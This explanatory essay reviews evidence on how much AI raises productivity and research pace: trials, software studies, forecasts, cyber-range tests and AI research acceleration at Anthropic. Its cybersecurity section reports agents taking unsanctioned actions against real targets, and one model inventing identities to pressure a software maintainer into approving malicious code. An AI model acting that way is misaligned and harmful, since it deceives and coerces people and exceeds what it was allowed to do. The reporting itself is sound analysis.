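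One solution is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

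Fable 5 was in use by July, about five months after Opus 4.6 came out. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 2.6-fold in five months, which is more than people's speed rose on this task. One task is not enough to establish a general ratio, and running time is an unusually clear target. The pilot also doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. It is still good evidence that a better model can make a skilled person faster, and it avoids the refusals that spoiled the previous trial.

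### Novices in a laboratory

People willing to work without AI are easier to find among those who do not yet depend on it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

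The researchers had chosen these models for their results on biology benchmarks. Leading models already outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, planning laboratory procedures and diagnosing failed experiments. If such scores carried over to the laboratory, a novice with a model should have had something like an expert adviser.

The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On growing cells alone, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

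Only nine people finished, so the main result could have missed a real benefit. The researchers therefore combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures and had higher completion at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. These results make a modest benefit plausible and a very large one unlikely.

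The participants' chats help explain the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong when people needed a specific answer for their own experiment. Some of the work also depends on manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

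Current models are much stronger, so the 1.4 is not a usable estimate for them. But the trial is one of the clearest cases in which models with expert-level scores gave users little measurable benefit. The models lacked some of the necessary abilities, and so did the novices, who had to know what to ask and notice when an answer was wrong. A benchmark that gives the model a complete question doesn't test whether users have those skills.

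### Faster tasks and more valuable work

In a trial with fixed tasks, people with and without AI do the same work, but in ordinary jobs people also change what they do when AI makes some of their work easier. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that estimates of how much AI helps therefore depend on whether one measures the work people used to do, the work they do now, or the value of what they produce.

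Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week and spends one of them making charts. If AI makes charting ten times as fast, the same work takes 39.1 hours, a gain of about 2%. But because each chart now takes so little time, the analyst starts spending five hours a week on charts and makes as many as would once have taken 50 hours. Without AI, the new week's work would take 85 hours, so the analyst appears to be 2.1 times as productive. The true gain in value is between 2% and 110%, probably near the low end, because the analyst never thought most of those charts worth making by hand. Cunningham and Whitfill call such work "Cadillac tasks".

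A May note by METR (2026) on the same problem gives an example. Chat records suggest that Claude cuts the time for the tasks people bring to it by 80%, making them five times as fast. If those tasks make up 11% of all work, a standard approximation gives a gain in total output of 0.11 × ln(5), or roughly 17%. METR thinks this is probably too high, because the requests people send to Claude may not be typical of the broader tasks they belong to.

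People seem partly aware of the difference. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. In one version of the value question, the median was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and a predicted 2.5 for March 2027.

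The rise is more informative than the levels. METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, found that developers were slower with AI, although the survey covers different people and work. Seven respondents put their gain at tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

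### One company's attempt to double its output

Records of finished work avoid the problem of self-reporting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a code change submitted for review. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

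Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Other changes at the company could account for part of the rise, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using colleagues' output in the same months to remove the general trend. This gave a more cautious estimate of a 1.46-fold increase.

The announcement itself had little effect. Developers' output rose about 12% when they started using AI and doubled after around nine months of use. The normal-technology account of diffusion would predict a delay for learning, but nine months is far shorter than the decades it expects for the economy as a whole. The models also improved during those months, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from that of more practice.

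The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people apparently didn't split their work into smaller pieces, though a target of this kind gives them a reason to. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The age of the code mattered more, as adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. This may be one reason the developers in METR's first trial, who worked on mature projects, did so badly with AI.

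The proportion of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, these measures would not reveal code that works but is hard to maintain, or faults that nobody has noticed yet.

People were also looking less closely. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and the company filled the gap with automated review:

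| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had left on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no sign of AI. Some of the apparent productivity gain may therefore come from less checking, and the resulting problems would appear later, if at all.

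He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Developers also chose when to start using AI, and estimates of the average effect of adoption from other statistical methods range from 14% to 42%. Monthly spending on Claude Code, one of the tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, or about $19 per pull request by the end. That is little compared with an engineer's pay, so cost is unlikely to stop other companies from trying the same thing.

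### From code to software that people use

A merged change is still an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, through the later stages. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. These are the combined effects of all three:

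| What developers produced | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Measures further from typing code rose less. Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%, and adding both kinds of agent brought the increase to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Someone still had to decide what to build, review the code and prepare it for users, and some of the extra code was presumably not good enough to merge.

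The effect had disappeared by the time software reached its users. Demirer and colleagues collected data from four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, by amounts that varied between marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps found almost no audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones, and the data don't show which. People also want only so many apps, so flat usage doesn't prove that AI failed to make developers more productive.

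Counting releases could miss progress if each release now contains more. The study also has no direct measure of quality and misses software that companies build for their own use. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) fills some of these gaps with records from 718 firms up to March 2026. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of work items the firms completed did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The items also did not seem to have become larger, judging by a model that predicted how long each would take an engineer.

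Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall to code review, which took longer, drew more comments and led to more requests for revision. They find no significant change in employment, and rule out that adopting agents cut the firms' total staff by more than 2.9%. Their estimates for code are much lower than those of He or Demirer, partly because they count a whole firm as an adopter even if many of its engineers rarely use the tools.

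AI's share of code is a poor guide to how much it raises output, because AI often writes code that a person would otherwise have written. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%.

### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula shows how a large speed-up in one part of a job can become a small one overall. Let *s* be the share of the original working time that AI accelerates, and *k* the factor by which it accelerates that part. The rest of the job takes as long as before, so

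total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

For commits and releases, *k* = 2.8 and a total gain of 1.3 imply that *s* is about 0.36. If a release used to take 100 hours, AI would have sped up 36 hours of that work, which now take 13. The other 64 hours are unchanged, so the release takes 77 hours, and 100/77 is about 1.3.

This is not an estimate of how developers spend their time, because the 2.8 is an increase in the number of commits, not a measured speed. If *k* is instead the 17.3-fold increase in lines of code, the same gain in releases implies that *s* is only about 0.24. The choice of measure affects how much more improvement to expect. Even instant coding could raise the total gain to no more than 1.56 if *s* is 0.36, or 1.32 if *s* is 0.24, and developers have nearly reached the lower limit.

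Here is the total speed-up for other values:

| Share accelerated | k = 2.8 | k = 10 | k = 100 | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.4 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.8 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Along the top row, better coding soon stops making much difference, which is why sceptics expect rapid progress on coding benchmarks to have limited effects. But under the same formula, steady progress could also lead to a sudden jump in impact. When AI is already very fast at the tasks it can do, extending it from 90% of the work to 99% can multiply output several times over. Measurements taken while *s* is small would give little warning of this unless someone also tracked which tasks still needed a person.

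The formula assumes that the remaining work stays the same, but the studies of code review contradict this. If AI's code added 20% to the other 64 hours in the example, the gain would fall from 1.3 to 1.1. AI can also take over some of the remaining work, as it has with code reviews at the company He and colleagues studied. That raises *s*, though the gain is real only if the AI reviews are good enough.

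Another assumption is that every release needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, so extra code can't make up for a shortage of review. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is zero when inputs are needed in fixed proportions. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. That would raise the gain in the example only from 1.30 to 1.33, but it would raise the limit with instant coding from 1.56 to 1.81.

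### Research output inside Anthropic

The increase in code has been larger at AI companies, which employ the people whose output matters most for recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) tried to work out what that implies for their research.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. Under a strict bottleneck, their total output could at most double, and they would have no reason to write more than twice as much code, since the extra would have to wait for the rest of the work. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that additional code has some value even when other work has not kept up. With an elasticity of 1, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Other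 elasticities from 0.5 to 2 give almost the same answer. Kwa's central estimate is a little lower, about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up routine coding more than important coding.

All this assumes that a line of new code is worth roughly as much as a line of old code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, Kwa's estimate drops to about 2. Researchers may also be producing software they barely need, or writing code because it has become fun. The GitHub data strengthen these objections, since lines of code rose 17-fold but releases only 1.3-fold. Kwa still thinks a gain below 2 is unlikely, but others at METR disagree with the analysis.

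Speeding up researchers speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rough rule in which the overall speed-up is the researchers' speed-up to the power 0.55. Under this rule, a researcher speed-up of 2.83 times speeds up progress by 1.77 times, and doubling the pace of progress would take researchers who are about 3.5 times as productive.

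METR later examined the pace of progress at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. If 80% of the extra pace comes from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8, almost exactly what Kwa's rule gives.

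That agreement is partly luck. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

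Even so, the assessment is the most direct evidence that AI assistance is speeding up the development of a finished product, in this case better models, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. But "better" here means better performance on well-defined tasks, so the assessment supports faster improvement in the kind of capabilities that benchmarks measure. It does not show whether Anthropic's models are improving any faster at work that depends on judgment.

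## The case for capability trends as the leading signal

Some people treat capability trends as the earliest sign of a discontinuity in AI's impact, even if benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. They argue that AI systems become able to do a task before anyone relies on them for it, and that capabilities have improved steadily enough to forecast. They also argue that some of AI's effects don't require wide adoption, so these effects could follow a gain in capability within months.

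That capability comes before use is nearly a truism, since nobody can use an ability that doesn't exist. It is informative only if the gap between the two is fairly predictable, and so far the gap has varied a lot. ChatGPT users mostly ignored the "thinking" models for almost a year, until OpenAI switched them on automatically. Novices in a laboratory got little measurable help from models with expert-level scores in biology.

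Narayanan and Kapoor attribute such delays mainly to how slowly people and organisations adapt. Dwarkesh (2025), a podcast host who interviews AI researchers, argues instead that large companies haven't rebuilt their work around AI because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of a language model. If he is right, use could rise quickly once models gain the missing abilities, such as learning on the job. But most benchmarks don't test those abilities, so they wouldn't give advance notice of the rise.

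Revenue is one measure of use. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. The main capability measures had started rising faster in spring 2024, so the order of events fits the argument. However, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and combined growth speeds up as the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total. For example, if one company starts with ten times the revenue of another and grows 3.5-fold a year while the smaller one grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. The figures show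 that use is growing extremely fast, but not that it responded to faster progress in capability.

### Forecasts against outcomes

Even the people who follow the trend most closely have missed in both directions when forecasting it. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that August was plausible. GPT-5 came out in August with a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate, and cut the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%.

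Greenblatt also forecast that horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years. That rate implies a horizon of about 16 hours by November 2026 when starting from GPT-5, or 24 hours using METR's later, higher estimate for GPT-5. In its November update, METR estimated recent models' horizons at about a working week.

Cotra made the opposite pair of mistakes. The January 2026 forecast of 24 hours was too low, and in March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December if anyone could still measure it. The table sets these forecasts beside METR's results, taking a working week as 40 hours:

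| Date of forecast | Expected 50% horizon | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 8 hours plausible by August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| August 2025 | 16–24 hours by November 2026 | About 40 hours |
| January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |
| March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |

The year isn't quite over, and the 40-hour figure comes from a newer task suite than the one the forecasters had in mind. Still, each forecast was within about two doublings of the result, or roughly seven months of progress at the recent pace. That is a good record for predictions about a new technology, and it is accurate enough to be useful to someone who wants to know what software agents will be able to do next year.

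Over longer periods the errors grow, because people disagree about the slope. After four years, a horizon that doubles every 110 days is about 26 times as long as one that doubles every 170 days. Greenblatt and Cotra also both changed their forecasts a good deal in response to one or two models. Greenblatt switched to forecasting slower growth just before a year of fast growth, and Cotra appears to have raised the forecast too far after a single result with a very wide uncertainty interval.

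*AI 2027* predicted an accelerating curve. Naam's ratios imply that the scenario had an 80% horizon of about 22 hours for this autumn. METR's latest result suggests about eight hours, which would put the real trend some five months behind. Naam's estimate of 27 hours for the best model in September would put the trend slightly ahead, but that estimate is shaky. METR's data also don't show that the doubling time is still shrinking, so they don't yet confirm the predicted acceleration.

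*AI 2027* looks too cautious about the speed of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario, and notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If both comparisons are right, AI began to speed up research at shorter task horizons than the scenario assumed, so someone who predicted the horizons correctly could still have been wrong about how much AI would speed up research.

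Forecasts of general ability are harder to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a March 2025 document in which Anthropic expected "powerful AI systems" by late 2026 or early 2027 that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt was sceptical of this forecast. That period has not ended, and the forecast now looks much better for mathematics than for the routine work of a research group such as Epoch AI.

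### From competition mathematics to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, sets new problems every year, so leaked answers can't easily explain a good score. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 of the 42 points, one short of a gold medal. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35, enough for gold. A critic could reasonably have said that these scores revealed little about research, because somebody has already solved every contest problem, usually in a page or two, whereas a research problem may have no short solution, or no solution at all.

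The research results came about 15 months later. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well efficient algorithms can approximate the best answer. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts the same day that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems.

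This is the best example so far of a test score being an early sign of something people wanted for its own sake. The gap between contest problems and research closed within a year and a half, though the critic was right that they require different abilities. No profession had to reorganise first, because one company could run the model itself.

The success rate was still low. Another of Mowshowitz's posts, *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly 9%. A proof also affects mathematics first, and may take years to affect anything else.

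### Cybersecurity tests and real incidents

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small and weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI has built.

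Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. As Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains, AISI built it with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The model starts on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no login. To win, it has to recover the stored, scrambled password of the administrator who controls the research systems. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had none, and AISI gave the models no hints beyond the objective. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

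| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months on the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to hold for a lot longer.

Steady improvement can produce a rise from no successes to nothing but successes, even though the rise looks like a jump in capability. An attack succeeds only if every step does. If a model completes each step of a ten-step attack 70% of the time, the attack succeeds in about 3% of runs. At 95% per step it succeeds in about 60% of runs, and at 99% in about 90%. The result therefore doesn't establish a discontinuity in capability, although the distinction would make no practical difference to the owner of such a network.

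The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so the public versions should be harder to misuse. The range had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder, and one of Windows' main password defences was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Real companies have staff who watch for attacks, but they also have careless users and forgotten old machines, so it isn't obvious whether a typical company would be harder or easier to attack than Zero Energy.

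Some evidence comes from outside the simulations. In July, AISI ran a single cyber challenge 122 times with several models that could access the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. A summary published alongside Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes one AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. METR has also examined how agents behaved in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

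These incidents show that agents will use such skills on live targets, sometimes when nobody asked them to. They don't show how much damage criminals or governments have done with AI, which would matter most here. So test results have improved much more than measured harm has increased. That could mean safeguards and limited access are working, or that the harm will come later.

Cybersecurity is still the clearest example of an effect that needs little diffusion. An attacker can use a new model on the day it becomes available, without retraining staff or waiting for a regulator. Defenders have to update old systems and change how people work, so slow diffusion, which makes most of AI's effects gradual, would make this one worse. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to Zero Energy by urging organisations to reassess their defences, so a capability test has already served as an early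 warning.

### Easy checking and the decision to delegate

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that mathematics and hacking are exceptional because success in them is easy to verify. A proof checker can determine whether a formal proof is valid, and an attacker can tell whether a password works. Tasks that are easy to check are also easier to train on. In its study of whether capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

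Easy checking also makes a capability usable sooner. Suppose a task would take a person *T* hours, and checking the AI's attempt takes *C* hours. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the person does the whole task by hand. The expected time with AI is C + (1 − p)T, so delegation saves

T − (C + (1 − p)T) = pT − C

Delegating a problem saves time on average when the chance of success, *p*, is greater than *C*/*T*, the checking time divided by the time a human would need to solve it. If a mathematician would need 1,000 hours, a 9% chance of success justifies up to 90 hours of checking per attempt, and a computer can check a formal proof with very little human time. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with formal proofs, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. Ordinary checking is less reliable. Retraction Watch reports that a sign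 error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts the day after posting them.

An attacker may lose little more than computing time on a failed attempt. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, each successful break-in would cost about $1,700 even if only 10% of attempts succeeded.

Office work is often slow to check, because a reviewer may have to redo much of the analysis. Suppose an eight-hour task takes six hours to check. If the AI succeeds 50% of the time, delegating the task loses two hours on average, but at 80% it saves 0.4 hours. A manager who does this calculation will switch from delegating none of these tasks to delegating all of them once the success rate passes the break-even point of 75%, even though the AI has improved smoothly.

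METR's curve gives a rough idea of how long the change would take. With the slope of 0.86 used earlier, a model completes half of all eight-hour tasks when its 50% horizon is 8 hours and 80% when its horizon is 40. That is 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the recent pace. The right-hand columns show how many tasks people would delegate if *C*/*T* varied from one task to another:

| *p* on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon needed | Hours saved when *C* = 6 | Delegated if *C*/*T* is spread from 0 to 1 | Delegated if *C*/*T* is spread from 0.7 to 0.8 |
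|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 hours | −2.0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 13 hours | −1.2 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 21 hours | −0.4 | 70% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 29 hours | 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 40 hours | 0.4 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 103 hours | 1.2 | 90% | 100% |

If all the tasks have similar checking costs, models go from being used for none of them to being used for all of them while the horizon rises from 21 hours to 40, which takes about three months. If checking costs vary widely, as they surely do across an economy, models start being used for some new tasks every month and total use rises smoothly. Differences in *T* smooth the rise further, because a model with a given horizon has a higher *p* on short tasks than on long ones. One occupation could therefore change abruptly while national employment statistics barely moved.

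Even in that occupation, use changes more abruptly than output. Just above the break-even point, delegation saves almost no time, and at *p* = 0.8 it saves only 5% of an eight-hour day. A sudden rise in adoption would therefore be poor evidence of a sudden rise in productivity.

A fall in checking costs could cause a bigger jump. If a trustworthy automatic reviewer cut *C* from six hours to two, an AI with a success rate of only 0.5 would go from losing two hours to saving two. It would also affect many occupations at once, which removes the smoothing. The AI judge that was too lenient with freelance work shows that such a reviewer doesn't yet exist for everything, but it is a more likely source of a break in impact than another doubling of the horizon. (People can also cut *C* by checking less carefully, which simply moves the cost to whoever finds the mistakes.)

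Cotra describes another way a steady trend could have an abrupt effect. Most year-long projects are made of pieces that take a few weeks, and teams of people already divide them up. Once agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, AI managers might be able to split projects of almost any size among AI workers. Cotra suspects that this won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task. Reliability is also a problem, because a project with ten such pieces, each with an 80% chance of success, would go entirely right only 11% of the time unless something caught the errors along the way.

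### Faster research inside one company

AI research could also change without widespread adoption of AI, because the companies that build the best models can use them to help develop the next ones. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast is the strongest evidence that this has started.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that scores on it have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would also make the later growth look faster than it was. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

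The estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration isn't real.

Public releases alone provide weaker evidence. Mowshowitz points out that the released models could be read as a single step up at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress afterwards. The newest internal models make that reading much less plausible. METR dated each internal model from the day most employees could use it, which was the only date available for some models because Anthropic never released them. People outside the company can therefore see only part of the leading signal for this kind of impact.

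There is disagreement about how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, because progress also comes from more computing power for training. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of the work, so researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner when people find them faster.

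Kwa's rule for the same conversion gives only about 3.5. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which fits Cotra's figure. But METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and people have repeatedly overestimated how much AI helps them. Under Kwa's rule, a 12-fold gain in staff speed would speed up progress almost fourfold, well above what METR found. Either the staff are exaggerating or something other than their own speed limits progress more than Kwa's rule allows.

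Readers can't settle this from the public report. The redactions cover important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is plausible because a list of what speeds up AI research would be useful to a competitor. METR's staff did not try the unreleased models themselves. Bot Mutiny adds that, partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

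Anthropic's public statements also lagged behind what it knew. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that it had already passed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

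In May, METR (2026) reviewed the previous report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

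All this happened while surveys and company accounts still showed modest gains from AI elsewhere, much as Cotra had predicted in the 2025 conversation with Narayanan. The capability trend has sped up at one company, and this is perhaps the start of a break in impact on AI research, but there is not yet a break in the wider economy. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although staff reported early signs of such contributions.

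The more alarming forecasts depend on the acceleration compounding, with each faster generation of models speeding up the next. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation on this assumption leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra also explains in the same post that compounding isn't automatic, because as ideas get harder to find, AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. A single measured doubling, which might really be a factor of 1.3 or 3, can't show which effect is stronger, but a second assessment in 2027 could. If Anthropic's pace had risen well beyond twice the old rate by then, the acceleration would be compounding, and if it were still about double, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would be cancelling out the extra help.
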